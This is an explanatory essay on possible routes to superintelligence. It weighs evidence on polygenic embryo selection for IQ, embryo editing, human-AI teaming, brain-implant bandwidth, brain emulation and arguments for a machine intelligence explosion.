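A couple's embryos are siblings, so a polygenic score is useful for choosing among them only if it predicts differences between siblings. Scores developed on unrelated people can partly reflect the home environment, because parents who carry variants associated with long schooling pass on some of those variants and also tend to provide a home that helps children at school. A score can therefore look accurate when it compares children from different homes but be much less accurate within one home. King's College London's *What do polygenic scores really predict* describes a study of a large group of twins aged seven to 26 that measured prediction separately within families, between families and across the population. Cognitive and educational traits show some of the strongest effects of this sort.

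Nucleus's 19 percent comes from comparing about 40,000 siblings in the UK Biobank, so it avoids this problem, but it has other weaknesses. The "IQ" is the Biobank's test of verbal and numerical reasoning, and the figure includes a correction for the test's unreliability. The correction is legitimate, because an imprecise test hides part of any real connection, but it makes the percentage an estimate for perfectly measured ability, which nobody observed. All the siblings were of European ancestry. *Building Better Scores For Embryo Screening*, from the rival company Herasight, explains that accuracy generally falls in proportion to the genetic distance between the people a score was developed on and the people it is used for.

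Herasight makes similar claims. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* reported that the company entered the market with an IQ predictor worth six to nine extra points, and Fechtel (2026), in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, quotes a Herasight scientist's figure of up to nine. If Herasight's score had the same spread as Nucleus's, a gain of nine points would take about 24 embryos, far more than most couples have. In the preprint *Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability*, the score explained 16.4 percent of the variance in the Biobank's test. That figure is close to Nucleus's but not comparable with it, because it describes variance across the population rather than differences between siblings. The preprint also tested the score on 4,642 pairs of siblings.

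A journal published a fuller paper on the score, *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026), in April, but Herasight withheld the details of its algorithm as a trade secret. According to the *Editor's Note*, two reviewers accepted this and one strongly recommended rejection unless the company supplied the details. Other scientists therefore can't rebuild the score to check it. The companies' results agree fairly well with each other and with what one would expect from the genetics, which makes them more credible, but both companies tested a product they sell.

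Nobody can yet compare a prediction made for an embryo with the adult it became. The oldest known children from commercially screened embryos are a little over five, according to City News Service's *Super babies?*, and there were only hundreds of them in 2025.

### The doctors and the advertising watchdog

The American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM), the main professional body for fertility doctors in the United States, opposes polygenic screening of embryos. In December 2025, a joint report from its ethics and practice committees concluded that the screening was not ready for clinical practice and that clinics should not offer it, because the predictions were uncertain (ASRM, 2025). On intelligence, the ethics committee's opinion, *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2025), says only that doctors should not use the tests to select nonmedical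 traits and that such selection is outside the scope of reproductive medicine. The committee's detailed case is about predicting disease, where the scores have a medical purpose, and it gives no estimate of its own for IQ.

Doctors also worry that selecting for one trait may change others, because many variants affect several traits. The medical geneticist Susan Klugman told Michigan Public (2026) that parents may unknowingly select for a disease this way. MeteoWeb's *Selezione genetica degli embrioni per quoziente intellettivo* (2026) mentions analyses that link selection for success at school to a higher rate of bipolar disorder. Such links can also be helpful. Herasight's Jonathan Anomaly says in SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* that embryos with a low risk of schizophrenia also tend to have a lower risk of severe depression and bipolar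 disorder. Any side effects are probably small for a gain of a few points, because the couple could have had the chosen embryo anyway, but they are more serious when selection is strong.

The National Advertising Division, the US advertising industry's self-regulatory body, objected on different grounds. On September 11, 2026, a week before Sadeghi's announcement, it recommended that Nucleus stop implying it can accurately determine which embryo will be the smartest. According to the decision, as quoted by Freedom Bunker, the company's evidence did not show that the service could accurately pick the embryo with the highest IQ from several. MeteoWeb adds that the reviewers did not accept an average benefit in very large groups as proof that the test could reliably rank four or five real embryos. Nucleus disagreed and said it would appeal. Its executives describe the scores as assessments of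 probability, not certainties.

The watchdog's point holds even if every number in the white paper is right. A score that explains 19 percent of the variance in intelligence between siblings has a correlation of 0.44 with their intelligence. The higher-scoring of two embryos would therefore be the more intelligent about 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The standard deviation around each prediction is about 9.5 points, which is larger than the expected gain. Couples who used the test could gain five points on average, even though many of them would have had a more intelligent child by choosing at random. The white paper's claim about averages is plausible, but it is mostly false to tell parents that the test can identify their smartest embryo.

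### More embryos and more generations

Selection could raise intelligence more if parents had hundreds of embryos to choose from. In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom calculated how much more. They assumed a much better score than any that exists. Its predictions for a couple's embryos would have a spread of 7.5 IQ points, which amounts to predicting half of the variance between siblings. The table compares their assumption with Nucleus's score.

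| Embryos to choose from | Best of *n*, in standard deviations | Gain with Nucleus's score (spread 4.6) | Gain with a spread of 7.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.6 points | 4.2 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 5.4 points | 8.7 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 7.1 points | 11.5 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 11.6 points | 18.8 points |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 15.0 points | 24.3 points |

Selecting from a thousand embryos instead of ten only doubles the gain, because extreme draws from a bell curve are rare. Even the largest gain in the table would only make an otherwise average child very bright.

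Shulman and Bostrom's larger numbers come from repeating the selection. In iterated embryo selection, a laboratory would choose the best embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, and combine these into new embryos. It could repeat this process as many times as it liked before anyone became pregnant. A human generation takes twenty years or more, but in a dish it might take months. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that five rounds of choosing the best of ten embryos could add up to 65 points, and ten rounds up to 130. They gave these as upper limits because each round would yield less than the one before. They placed the final limit for this kind of selection between 100 and 300 points.

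If anything like that worked, the biological route could plausibly reach superintelligence. The most obvious obstacle is that nobody can yet make working human eggs and sperm from stem cells. The startup Conception hopes to turn ordinary blood cells into human eggs, but City News Service describes its research as early-stage.

The scores would also become less accurate with each round of egg and sperm formation, unless researchers knew which variants were causal. Most of the variants in a score have no effect themselves and are useful only because they usually sit near variants that do. Forming eggs and sperm reshuffles the chromosomes and separates some of these neighbours.

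Breeding repeatedly from one couple's embryos would also cause severe inbreeding, so the laboratory would have to bring in other couples' embryos. After five crosses with unrelated lines, about 3 percent of the child's DNA would come from the original couple. Many people who would pay for a smarter child of their own might not want a child so distantly related to them.

### Editing embryos

Editing would let a laboratory write the wanted variants into a single embryo instead of waiting for a lucky combination to turn up, but it would take many edits. If we take Nucleus's subway slogan that "IQ is 50% genetic" at face value, and assume for simplicity that 10,000 variants contribute equally to that half, each with equally common helpful and unhelpful forms, then each helpful copy would add about 0.15 IQ points. Raising a child's IQ by one standard deviation would take about 100 successful edits.

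Those edits would require knowing which variants cause the effect, because changing a marker that is only inherited alongside them would do nothing. Selection can work without that knowledge, because an embryo that inherits a marker usually inherits the stretch of chromosome around it, including the causal variant.

The most advanced recent experiment was much more modest. In June 2026 a team under the geneticist Dieter Egli at Columbia University released a study of base editing in very early human embryos. The older method, CRISPR-Cas9, cuts both strands of the DNA and relies on the cell to repair the break, which in embryos has sometimes deleted large pieces of DNA or destroyed a whole chromosome. Base editing changes one chemical letter into another and only nicks the DNA. According to Singularity Hub's account, reprinted in Simplify's *Nucleus Genomics*, the team changed the letter A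 to G in three genes. The edit to PCSK9, which helps regulate cholesterol, was meant to switch the gene off. The edits to HBG1 and HBG2 copied a natural variant that can ease sickle cell disease and a related blood disorder. The team was testing the method's safety and limits, and did not create any pregnancies.

The researchers found no signs of widespread DNA damage, which is an advance on the earlier work. But many of the embryos were mosaics, with the intended change in some cells and the original DNA in others. The unedited cells in such an embryo may outgrow the edited ones, and in some embryos the edited cells stopped dividing. A study that ends in the laboratory also can't detect harm that would appear only after birth. Egli told *Nature* that "you can't use it" in the clinic.

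None of the three genes was included for a link to intelligence, but people on both sides of the debate connected the work to it. *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes the genome-editing researcher Alexis Komor, who spoke of a "gateway to embryo editing to do enhancements". *Optimized Offspring* (D'Agostino, 2026) notes that Nucleus's chief clinical officer was a co-author, and the company has committed money to the next phase of the research.

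Editing a hundred variants is a much larger step than editing three genes. If each edit carried a one percent chance of serious harm, and the risks were independent, a hundred edits would seriously harm about 63 percent of the children. Parents might accept a one percent risk to spare a child a deadly disease, but they would be unlikely to accept a 63 percent risk for a higher IQ. Anomaly, whose company gives him reason to be hopeful, says that editing many variants at once "may be quite a few years away".

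### Beyond the observed human range

Even if engineers solved all of these problems, it would be uncertain what a person with, say, a thousand extra helpful variants would be like. In the simplified model, people have 20,000 places for a helpful copy and fill about 10,000 of them on average. Someone whose genes put them six standard deviations above the mean, a one-in-a-billion person, fills only about 10,400. An embryo with all 20,000 would come out 1,500 IQ points above average. Nobody believes that number, and the arithmetic can't be trusted much so far from the data. Still, the cleverest people who ever lived probably had far fewer helpful variants than is possible, which is why Shulman and Bostrom's ideas deserve to be taken seriously.

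The model assumes that the effects of genetic variants add up. Within the normal range that is a decent approximation, and researchers can test it even among unusual people. *Sibling similarity can reveal key insights into genetic architecture* describes a test that needs no DNA. If people are in the top one percent for a trait because of many small effects, their siblings should be closer to the average but still above it. For IQ, people in that group average about 40 points above the mean, so their siblings should average about 20 points above it. Siblings with ordinary scores would suggest another cause, such as a new mutation with a large effect. But such tests can only examine people who exist. Two variants that each help a little might help no more together than alone, or might do harm, and no survey can reveal the effect of a combination of thousands of variants that has never occurred.

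Animal breeding gives some reason for optimism. Modern meat chickens weigh several times as much as those of the 1950s did at the same age, so selection can push a trait far outside its original range without running out of variation. The same birds often have bad legs and weak hearts. Unlike anyone selecting for human intelligence, chicken breeders could accept these defects, discard their failures, and weigh the next batch a few weeks later. Growing more of the same tissue may also be easier to breed for than thinking better.

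It is unclear what the larger gains would mean. IQ is a ranking converted to a scale, which test makers set by testing large samples. A score of 130 means that a person did better than about 98 percent of people. A score of 200 would correspond to fewer than one person in 70 billion. That is more people than are alive, so no sample could establish what someone at that level can do. "A gain of 130 points" therefore describes a sum of genetic weights, and we can only guess whether it would produce a mind that surpasses the best humans in practically every field. Finding out carefully would mean going slightly beyond the known range, then waiting for those children to grow up and seeing how they fared before each further step.

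## Can AI tools, brain implants or brain emulation make people superintelligent?

Genetic enhancement has to wait for children to grow up, and Vinge expected computers to take people further and sooner. In 1993 he conjectured that extending people with computers and networks would be a much easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than pure AI. The tools of the last thirty years have made people better at many tasks. But in chess, the oldest example of a field where machines are far beyond any human, the machines reached that level without a human partner, and connections between brains and computers are still slow. Copying a human brain into software would avoid both difficulties, though nobody has yet faithfully copied even a fly's brain.

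### What became of the chess teams

One of Vinge's proposals was to let teams of a human and a computer enter chess tournaments. Programs could already beat almost everyone, and Vinge thought too few people had asked how a human could use a program to play even better than the program alone. He hoped such tournaments would help research on amplifying human intelligence, as admitting computers had helped AI research.

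The tournaments took place, and for a while they went as he had hoped. In León in 1998, Garry Kasparov and Veselin Topalov played a match in which each could use a computer. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid games a month earlier, but this match ended 3–3, probably because the computers caught the kind of tactical mistakes that had given Kasparov his advantage. In 2005, an online tournament allowed any combination of people and programs. Two American amateurs using three ordinary computers won it, finishing ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov credited the amateurs' skill in managing the programs, including knowing which one to consult and when to doubt it.

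Then the chess programs kept improving, and the best are now rated roughly 800 points above the best human. The human and computer rating scales don't match exactly, but under the standard formula a player rated 800 points lower scores about one percent of the possible points. Someone that much weaker who overrules the program is nearly always making a mistake. People still use programs in correspondence chess, where they take days over a move, and almost all top-level games end in draws.

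### When does the human still add anything?

Chess might be a special case, since it has fixed rules and a clear winner. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better on its own.

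The average hides two opposite results. Where people were the stronger partner, the team beat both, by 0.46. Where the AI was stronger, the team fell 0.54 short of the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks that used the same interface and an AI of the same accuracy:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |
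| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

Their explanation is that only people who are good at a task can tell when to trust the machine. Overruling an AI helps only if the person is right more often than the AI when they disagree, which gets harder as the AI improves. Suppose an AI gets 99 out of 100 answers right, and a careful expert fixes its one mistake but also changes two right answers to wrong ones. Together they get 98 right, one fewer than the AI alone.

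Most of those experiments used AI systems older than the current language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. The results from 420 papers were similar. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, which puts the average assisted person ahead of about 70 percent of unassisted ones. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI by itself, the teams scored 0.35 standard deviations lower than the person or the AI alone, whichever did better. Part of that shortfall may be a statistical artefact, because the higher of two noisy scores usually overstates true performance a little. The analysis also included only peer-reviewed experiments, and peer review is slow, so the AI in them is older and weaker than what people use now.

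People can gain little from an AI tool even when the tool outperforms them. In a 2024 trial, Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians a set of difficult cases. Those who could consult GPT-4 scored 76 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74 percent for those who had only the usual references. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without access to it.

Some of this is due to bad design. In more than 95 percent of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the human made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice, so the weaker judge was evaluating the stronger one. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the human and the AI in advance. The 2026 analysis found better results where people and AI divided the work, although those experiments may also have differed in other ways. In the 2024 analysis, tasks that involved creating something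 also looked more promising than those that involved choosing among fixed options.

Better teamwork with AI would help people get more done, but it is hard to see how it would produce a superintelligence that includes a person as a working part. While the AI is the weaker partner, the team is somewhat better than a good human. Once the AI is far stronger, any superintelligence in the team is the AI. In between, the team outperforms either partner alone, as happened in chess around 2005, but in chess that stage was short and the team's lead was not enormous.

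Vinge based the conjecture on the idea that building on human abilities should be easier than starting from nothing. That idea has held up better than the conjecture itself. AI companies built on human abilities by training language models on human writing, which gave them the benefit of what people had worked out without attaching a person to the machine.

### A society of people and machines

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue that no earlier jump in intelligence came from better individual brains. Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew. Language let knowledge accumulate over generations. Writing and bureaucracy produced institutions that could do things no member understood. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts, for example, had no idea of their effect on the wider economy. The authors expect the next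 jump to come in the same way, from eight billion people interacting with hundreds of billions of AI agents, and eventually trillions, and they think a contest between human and machine is the wrong picture.

Evans and colleagues also find that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 produce something like a debate when they work through a hard problem, with different points of view questioning and correcting one another. Nobody trained the models to do this. The researchers report that encouraging the debate improves the models' reasoning, and they take this as evidence that good thinking is social even within one mind.

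This is a good argument that the next superintelligence may be a society, but a weaker argument that the society must include people. If one model can hold the debate by itself, the society does not obviously need human members. The historical example has a similar gap, because scribes were indispensable when only trained humans could keep the grain accounts, and accounts no longer require them. By the paper's own numbers, people would make up less than one percent of the population once there were a trillion agents. The paper's strongest reason for keeping people in the system is political. It proposes that AI systems and human institutions check one another, as the branches of a government do, because no concentration of intelligence should regulate itself. That is a reason to give people authority, whether or not they make the system smarter.

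### What a brain implant carries

If people are falling behind as users of AI, one remedy would be to connect them to it more closely. Neuralink, the best-known brain-implant company, makes a device called the N1. A surgeon places it in the skull, and a robot inserts its flexible electrodes into the brain. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026) explains that the electrodes pick up electrical pulses from nearby neurons in the areas that control the hands and arms. When a paralysed person tries to move a hand, those neurons still fire, and software converts the pattern into the movement of a cursor, so the device conveys an intended movement rather than a train of thought.

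Engineers rate these brain implants in bits per second. One bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question, so someone who picks one of 1,024 equally likely targets every second sends 10 bits per second. Three participants in a 2017 Stanford trial reached between 1.4 and 3.7 bits per second, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second 'successful' human Neuralink implant*. By January 2026, several Neuralink participants had reached 8 to 10 bits per second, the range the company gives for an able-bodied person using a mouse. One of them, Nick, passed 10 in his first week, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026).

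Whether the claim of matching a mouse holds depends on the test, since *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* (2026) measured only about 5 to 6 bits per second for the mouse. It measured less than 0.5 for the Brainfingers device, which needs no surgery. Still, implants are making progress, which matters a great deal to the people who have them. Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026) reports that more than 30 people have now taken part in Neuralink's work. In November the US Food and Drug Administration allowed Neuralink to begin its first pivotal trial, the stage that normally comes before a company asks to sell a device.

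The software is improving along with the hardware. Neuralink has begun training it on more than 50,000 hours of participants' recordings. The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours* describes an experiment in which engineers moved a model from one participant to another, leaving 99 percent of it unchanged. The model still performed better than the second participant's existing decoder.

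Paradromics, a rival company, advertises a much higher rate of more than 200 bits per second, with a delay of 56 milliseconds. Live in the Future points out that these tests were in sheep. A sheep has no message to send, so the figure measures how much information the equipment can extract from a brain, not how fast a person could communicate through it.

### Is the connection what slows people down?

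In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that people perceive, decide and act at about 10 bits per second, whatever the task. An expert typist, for instance, types 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second.

Slow fingers can't be the whole explanation, because people take information in at a similar rate. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, and one record holder studied it for about 5.5 seconds, or roughly 12 bits per second. A champion who memorized a shuffled deck of cards in under 13 seconds reached about 18 bits per second. The highest figures in the survey, for reading, speech and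 recognizing objects, are between 28 and 50 bits per second. The senses deliver around a billion bits per second, and nobody knows why so little of this affects what a person does.

Applying the typist's arithmetic to implants puts them on the same scale:

| Activity | Words a minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| BrainGate2 trial participant, imagined typing | 22 | 1.8 |
| Neuralink participants, imagined finger movements | 40 | 3.3 |
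| Speech implant, 2023 | 62 | 5.2 |
| Expert typist | 120 | 10 |
| Neuralink's target for its speech trial | 140 | 11.7 |
| Recommended speed for a spoken presentation | 160 | 13.3 |

The first figure comes from Blackwell (2026), who reports that the participant made errors in 1.6 percent of words. (The cursor scores are higher than the typing scores because English text is predictable and the targets in a cursor test usually aren't.) Even Neuralink aims only to match ordinary conversation. Zheng and Meister predict that a healthy person with a perfect implant would do no better than that, and suggest that Elon Musk, who co-founded Neuralink because he finds fingers too slow, could use a telephone instead. They call the feeling that we have far more in our heads than we can express "the Musk illusion". A person could have any one of a thousand thoughts in the next second, and mistakes this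 for having all of them at once.

The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate leaves out unconscious control of the body, such as keeping one's balance, and that including it would give a far higher rate. But he found the case for conscious tasks strong, and those are the tasks that matter for thinking with a computer.

Matt Angle of Paradromics, who has a commercial interest in brain implants, argues in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* that an implant may have to record a great deal of neural activity to recover a small decision. A police camera similarly needs a sharp picture to read the few characters on a licence plate. Angle adds that people value the experience of seeing and moving for its own sake, and would not swap it for a spoken summary. These are good reasons to build better implants, but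 they don't imply that the implants would make anyone think faster. Angle accepts that the estimate weakens the idea that people are held back mainly by their bodies.

Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, notes that all the measurements come from people using their natural bodies, so the brain might form plans or meanings faster than they show. Better decoding could also save time by guessing the intended word early. But the brain prepares many words and movements that the person then drops. A device that transmitted all of them would send more bits per second, but the person wouldn't have said any more, because they would still have to choose which ones they meant. Jiang therefore expects real gains at first, then strongly diminishing ones.

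Sending abilities into the brain looks even harder. A pianist's skill depends on their own hands and years of correcting mistakes with them, so the pattern of activity in one pianist's brain would be of little use in another's.

Vinge anticipated some of this. He thought a link of 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients, but that merely implanting a grid of fast receivers in an adult brain would not add to the mind's own pathways. He suggested putting the interface in while the brain was forming, starting with animal embryos. A brain that grew up with the connection might not have the same speed limit. This is the most interesting way around the speed limit, but nobody could ethically try it on people for a very long time.

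### The case for merging with AI

Ray Kurzweil expects people to connect their brains to the cloud during the 2030s and their thinking to become mostly non-biological. Sam Altman wrote in 2017 that some kind of merger with AI was probably the best case for humanity, since two species that both want to dominate will come into conflict. He has since co-founded Merge Labs, which works on brain interfaces. Musk has said that Neuralink aims to give people a fast enough connection to live in symbiosis with AI.

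They argue, roughly, that AI will become much more capable than people, and that ordinary people will then be too slow to direct it or even to follow what it is doing. With a fast enough connection, they say, the AI would become part of the person, as the newer parts of the brain are, and its power would serve human purposes.

The argument works only if the connection is the bottleneck, and the evidence for that is poor. In 2024, Elon Musk expected Neuralink to go from about 10 bits per second to 100, then 1,000, and perhaps reach a megabit per second within five years, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*. A megabit per second is 100,000 times the rate at which Zheng and Meister think people can make decisions. At 10 bits per second, a person giving instructions for eight hours without a break would produce 36 kilobytes, about the size of a short text document.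 If Zheng and Meister are even roughly right, the rest of the megabit would carry signals that the person had not chosen to send.

A fast connection also does not determine whether the human or the machine half is in charge. Two companies can share an excellent data link and still have different goals. If the human half takes a second to approve what the machine half worked out in a millisecond, a rival machine that does not wait for approval will be faster. Merged minds would then be at a disadvantage unless laws or agreements restricted unmerged machines.

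In *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) borrows the writer David Brin's suggestion that the computer would supply the processing power and the biological part would supply "desire, setting goals and aims". This idea has some promise because a goal takes little information to convey. A passenger can direct a taxi by giving an address, without knowing how the engine works. Neuralink has shown something similar on a tiny scale. According to Tesla Mag, a participant who can't speak thinks "Hey Neuralink" and then a task, and an AI agent carries it out on the computer.

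Most goals can't be fully specified in advance the way an address can. Someone who wants a fair tax system or a good life for their children finds out what they want partly by examining the options, and a much more intelligent machine would choose which options to show them. The machine might also learn to predict the person's wishes so well that asking became a formality. The person would still have authority, which is worth having, but the intelligence would be in the machine, and much the same arrangement could exist with a keyboard. To make the *person* superintelligent, a merger would have to improve what the person understands, and no implant yet does that.

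By 2010 Vinge thought biology would not keep up with machines. He wrote that the human side of any network is limited to a few billion people, while the machine side has much more room to grow. He also suggested that machines might keep ordinary humans as a backup, because disasters can happen to any kind of being.

### Scanning and running a brain

Whole brain emulation would replace the biological brain while preserving what it does. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes an emulation from a simulation, which only produces the right outputs. A language model trained on someone's diary is a simulation. It could imitate the writer's style, but if you asked about a childhood event missing from the diary, it would probably make something up. An emulation would reproduce the brain processes that hold the memory, and would either remember the event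 or know that it didn't.

Building a brain emulation takes three kinds of work. Researchers first record the activity of neurons in living brains to learn how the cells behave. They then map the wiring of a dead brain by preserving it chemically, cutting it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photographing the slices with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its errors. Finally, programmers build a model that represents every neuron and connection, tune it until its activity matches the recordings, and attach it to a real or virtual body.

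Progress depends heavily on the size of the brain:

| Animal | Neurons (approximate) | Wiring mapped by 2025 | Models so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | 300 | Complete, about ten times over | Basic behaviours in a simulated body |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Complete for adult brains of both sexes | Whole-brain models that predict circuits for feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2 percent of the brain | Pieces of cortex with partly inferred wiring |
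| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, under a millionth of the brain | Feasibility tests with simplified neurons |

The fly models are impressive, but they leave out much of what happens in a fly's brain. In a real brain, learning changes the connections between neurons, and chemicals that spread through the brain alter how whole groups of neurons respond. Zanichelli and colleagues score existing models on ten such features, and no model of any animal does well on all ten. They also can't say which features a faithful emulation needs. It might need only neurons and their connections, or it might need the supporting cells and individual proteins as well.

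The cost of mapping has fallen quickly, from about $16,500 per neuron for the first roundworm to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae, mostly because AI does more of the tracing. At $100 per neuron, a mouse brain would still cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion. Those figures are underestimates, because mammalian neurons are larger and more tangled. To map a human brain for a billion dollars, the cost would have to fall to about a cent per neuron. The raw images of a human brain would fill at least two zettabytes before compression, or two billion one-terabyte drives.

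Computing power is less of an obstacle. The report puts a simulated mouse neuron at up to 4 million operations a second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. If human neurons needed no more than that, a whole brain would take about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, which a few hundred modern AI chips could supply in theory. Memory is the tighter limit, since a human brain would need 4,500 to 9,000 chips with 288 gigabytes each. AI companies already run larger clusters, but the chips would also have to exchange signals fast enough.

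The worst gap is in recordings of neural activity. Nobody has captured the activity of more than 90 percent of an animal's neurons at once, even in the roundworm. In mice the record is about a million neurons, roughly one percent of the brain, and physical limits may prevent anyone from ever recording a whole mammalian brain in such detail. The report proposes learning from small animals how a neuron's structure determines its behaviour, then inferring the behaviour of human neurons from their structure alone. That might work, but fewer than 500 people work directly in the field, and they have yet to demonstrate the method in a worm.

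### An explosion of copied humans

If somebody emulated a human being, the world could change very fast without anyone understanding how intelligence works. Robin Hanson describes such a world in *The Age of Em* (2016), where an "em" is an emulated person. Since ems would be easy to copy and employers would want the most productive people, Hanson expects most ems to be copies of a few hundred originals. A typical em would run about a thousand times faster than a biological human. With so many cheap workers, wages would fall to little more than the cost of the hardware. Hanson thinks the economy might double every month or so, which would make it about 4,000 times larger in a year. Ordinary humans could no longer earn a living by working, though those who owned property might become rich.

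With brain emulation, an intelligence explosion could begin with people. A thousand copies of one outstanding chip designer, each running a thousand times faster than the original, would do a million years of thinking every calendar year. Some of that thinking would go into designing faster chips, which would run more copies at higher speeds. Even if no copy were cleverer than the original, the group would far outperform any human organization. The copies could also experiment on copies of themselves to find changes that made them cleverer. Whether or not each copy counts as the same person as the original, the explosion would have started from human minds with human memories and motives.

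For this to happen, emulation has to arrive before AI can do the same work more cheaply. In 2016, Hanson thought it probably would, because the pace of progress AI researchers reported in their own fields implied that human-level software was centuries away. Language models have since made that order look very unlikely. AI already writes software and proves theorems, while the most advanced emulation project is still working on insects. AI is also one of the main reasons brain mapping has become cheaper, so advanced AI may well help build the first human emulation. In that case, machines would have taken over much of the research before the copied humans arrived.

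## Can an intelligence explosion happen in machines while people stay as they are?

The best-known arguments for an intelligence explosion do not require anyone to copy or improve a human brain. In these arguments, ordinary people build the first capable machine, and machines build the rest. Progress keeps accelerating if each machine can make a better successor in less time than the last step took. It is uncertain whether AI research works like that. According to one careful estimate, it is slightly more likely than not, but the acceleration would probably be mild and soon fade.

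### The argument, premise by premise

Good argued that a machine better than people at everything would also be better at designing machines, and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. He called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make" (quoted in Sandberg).

That conclusion doesn't quite follow from the premises, because a machine could be a better designer than any person and still be unable to design anything better than itself.

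Chalmers reports a parody of Good's argument from a teacher in an audience at Berkeley. Suppose a superteacher surpasses every existing teacher at every part of teaching. Training teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could train still better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects this to happen, because pupils' brains limit what teaching can achieve, and a teacher who is ten percent better does not usually produce pupils who are ten percent better at teaching. Good's inference therefore works only if designing machines differs from teaching in this respect.

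In 2010 Chalmers published a version that makes the missing step explicit. He writes "AI" for a machine at human level, "AI+" for one above it, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the smartest humans as they are beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises:

1. There will be AI within centuries.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ within decades.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ within decades.

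It follows that there will be AI++, unless something prevents machines from using their abilities to build successors. The obstacle could be a catastrophe, a shortage of resources, or a decision to stop.

Chalmers supports the first premise mainly with brain emulation, and adds that evolution produced intelligence without understanding it. The second premise rests on what he calls an extendible method, a way of building AI that still works when its users push it somewhat further. For instance, if engineers reached human-level AI by training a program on a large computer, they might exceed that level with a larger one. The method only has to extend a little, because this premise covers only the step from AI to AI+.

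The third premise needs a further assumption, the "proportionality thesis", which holds that when a designer becomes more intelligent, the systems it can design become more intelligent by at least as much. The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that the gains might shrink at every step. Gains of a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on never add up to more than one. Chalmers answers that his argument assumes a minimum size for each step. This answers McDermott's arithmetic, but the whole argument still depends on the thesis, and Chalmers accepts that the prospects for a full singularity may depend largely on whether it is true.

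He offers little direct evidence for the thesis. In 2010 he pointed out that a fairly small advantage in design ability let Alan Turing design a computer, while an average person designed nothing important. The philosopher David Thorstad replies, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, that this is a single case from the start of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing, yet they did not design computers. Both criticisms are fair, and one example can't support a claim about a long series of future steps.

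Chalmers has a fallback argument that does not require cleverer designs. A being that did in one second what the hundreds of geniuses of the Manhattan Project did in five years would far surpass any human organization, even if a human could have had each of its thoughts.

Neither argument has a premise about enhanced humans. People are involved only at the start, when they build the first machine. Enhanced people would be necessary only if ordinary people could not build an AI that could take over the research.

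### When does growth run away?

The simplest mathematical model of the feedback is

dA/dt = cA^φ

where A is the level of technology, t is time and c is a constant. The exponent φ measures how strongly today's technology speeds up further progress. Sandberg distinguishes three cases. If φ is 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes equally long. If φ is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. If φ is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and A reaches infinity on a definite date.

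Each doubling takes 2^(1−φ) times as long as the one before. With φ = 2, each takes half as long, so a first doubling of 12 months is followed by doublings of 6 months, 3 months and so on, and the infinite series takes 24 months in total. With φ = 0.5, each doubling takes about 41 percent longer than the last.

No real technology becomes infinite. Sandberg compares the infinities in these equations to those in theories of gravity, which mark where a theory stops applying. Growth must stop following the equations before the date when they reach infinity, but it may already have been very fast by then.

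The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff built a model of this kind in 1985 in which the number of human researchers stays constant. Money buys computers that act as additional researchers, and the larger research community makes computing cheaper at a faster rate. The model starts when machines reach roughly human ability, with the price of computing halving every four years. Sandberg calculates that the model reaches infinity in under five years if first-year spending buys as much research capacity as all the human researchers provide, and in about 21 years if it buys one percent as much.

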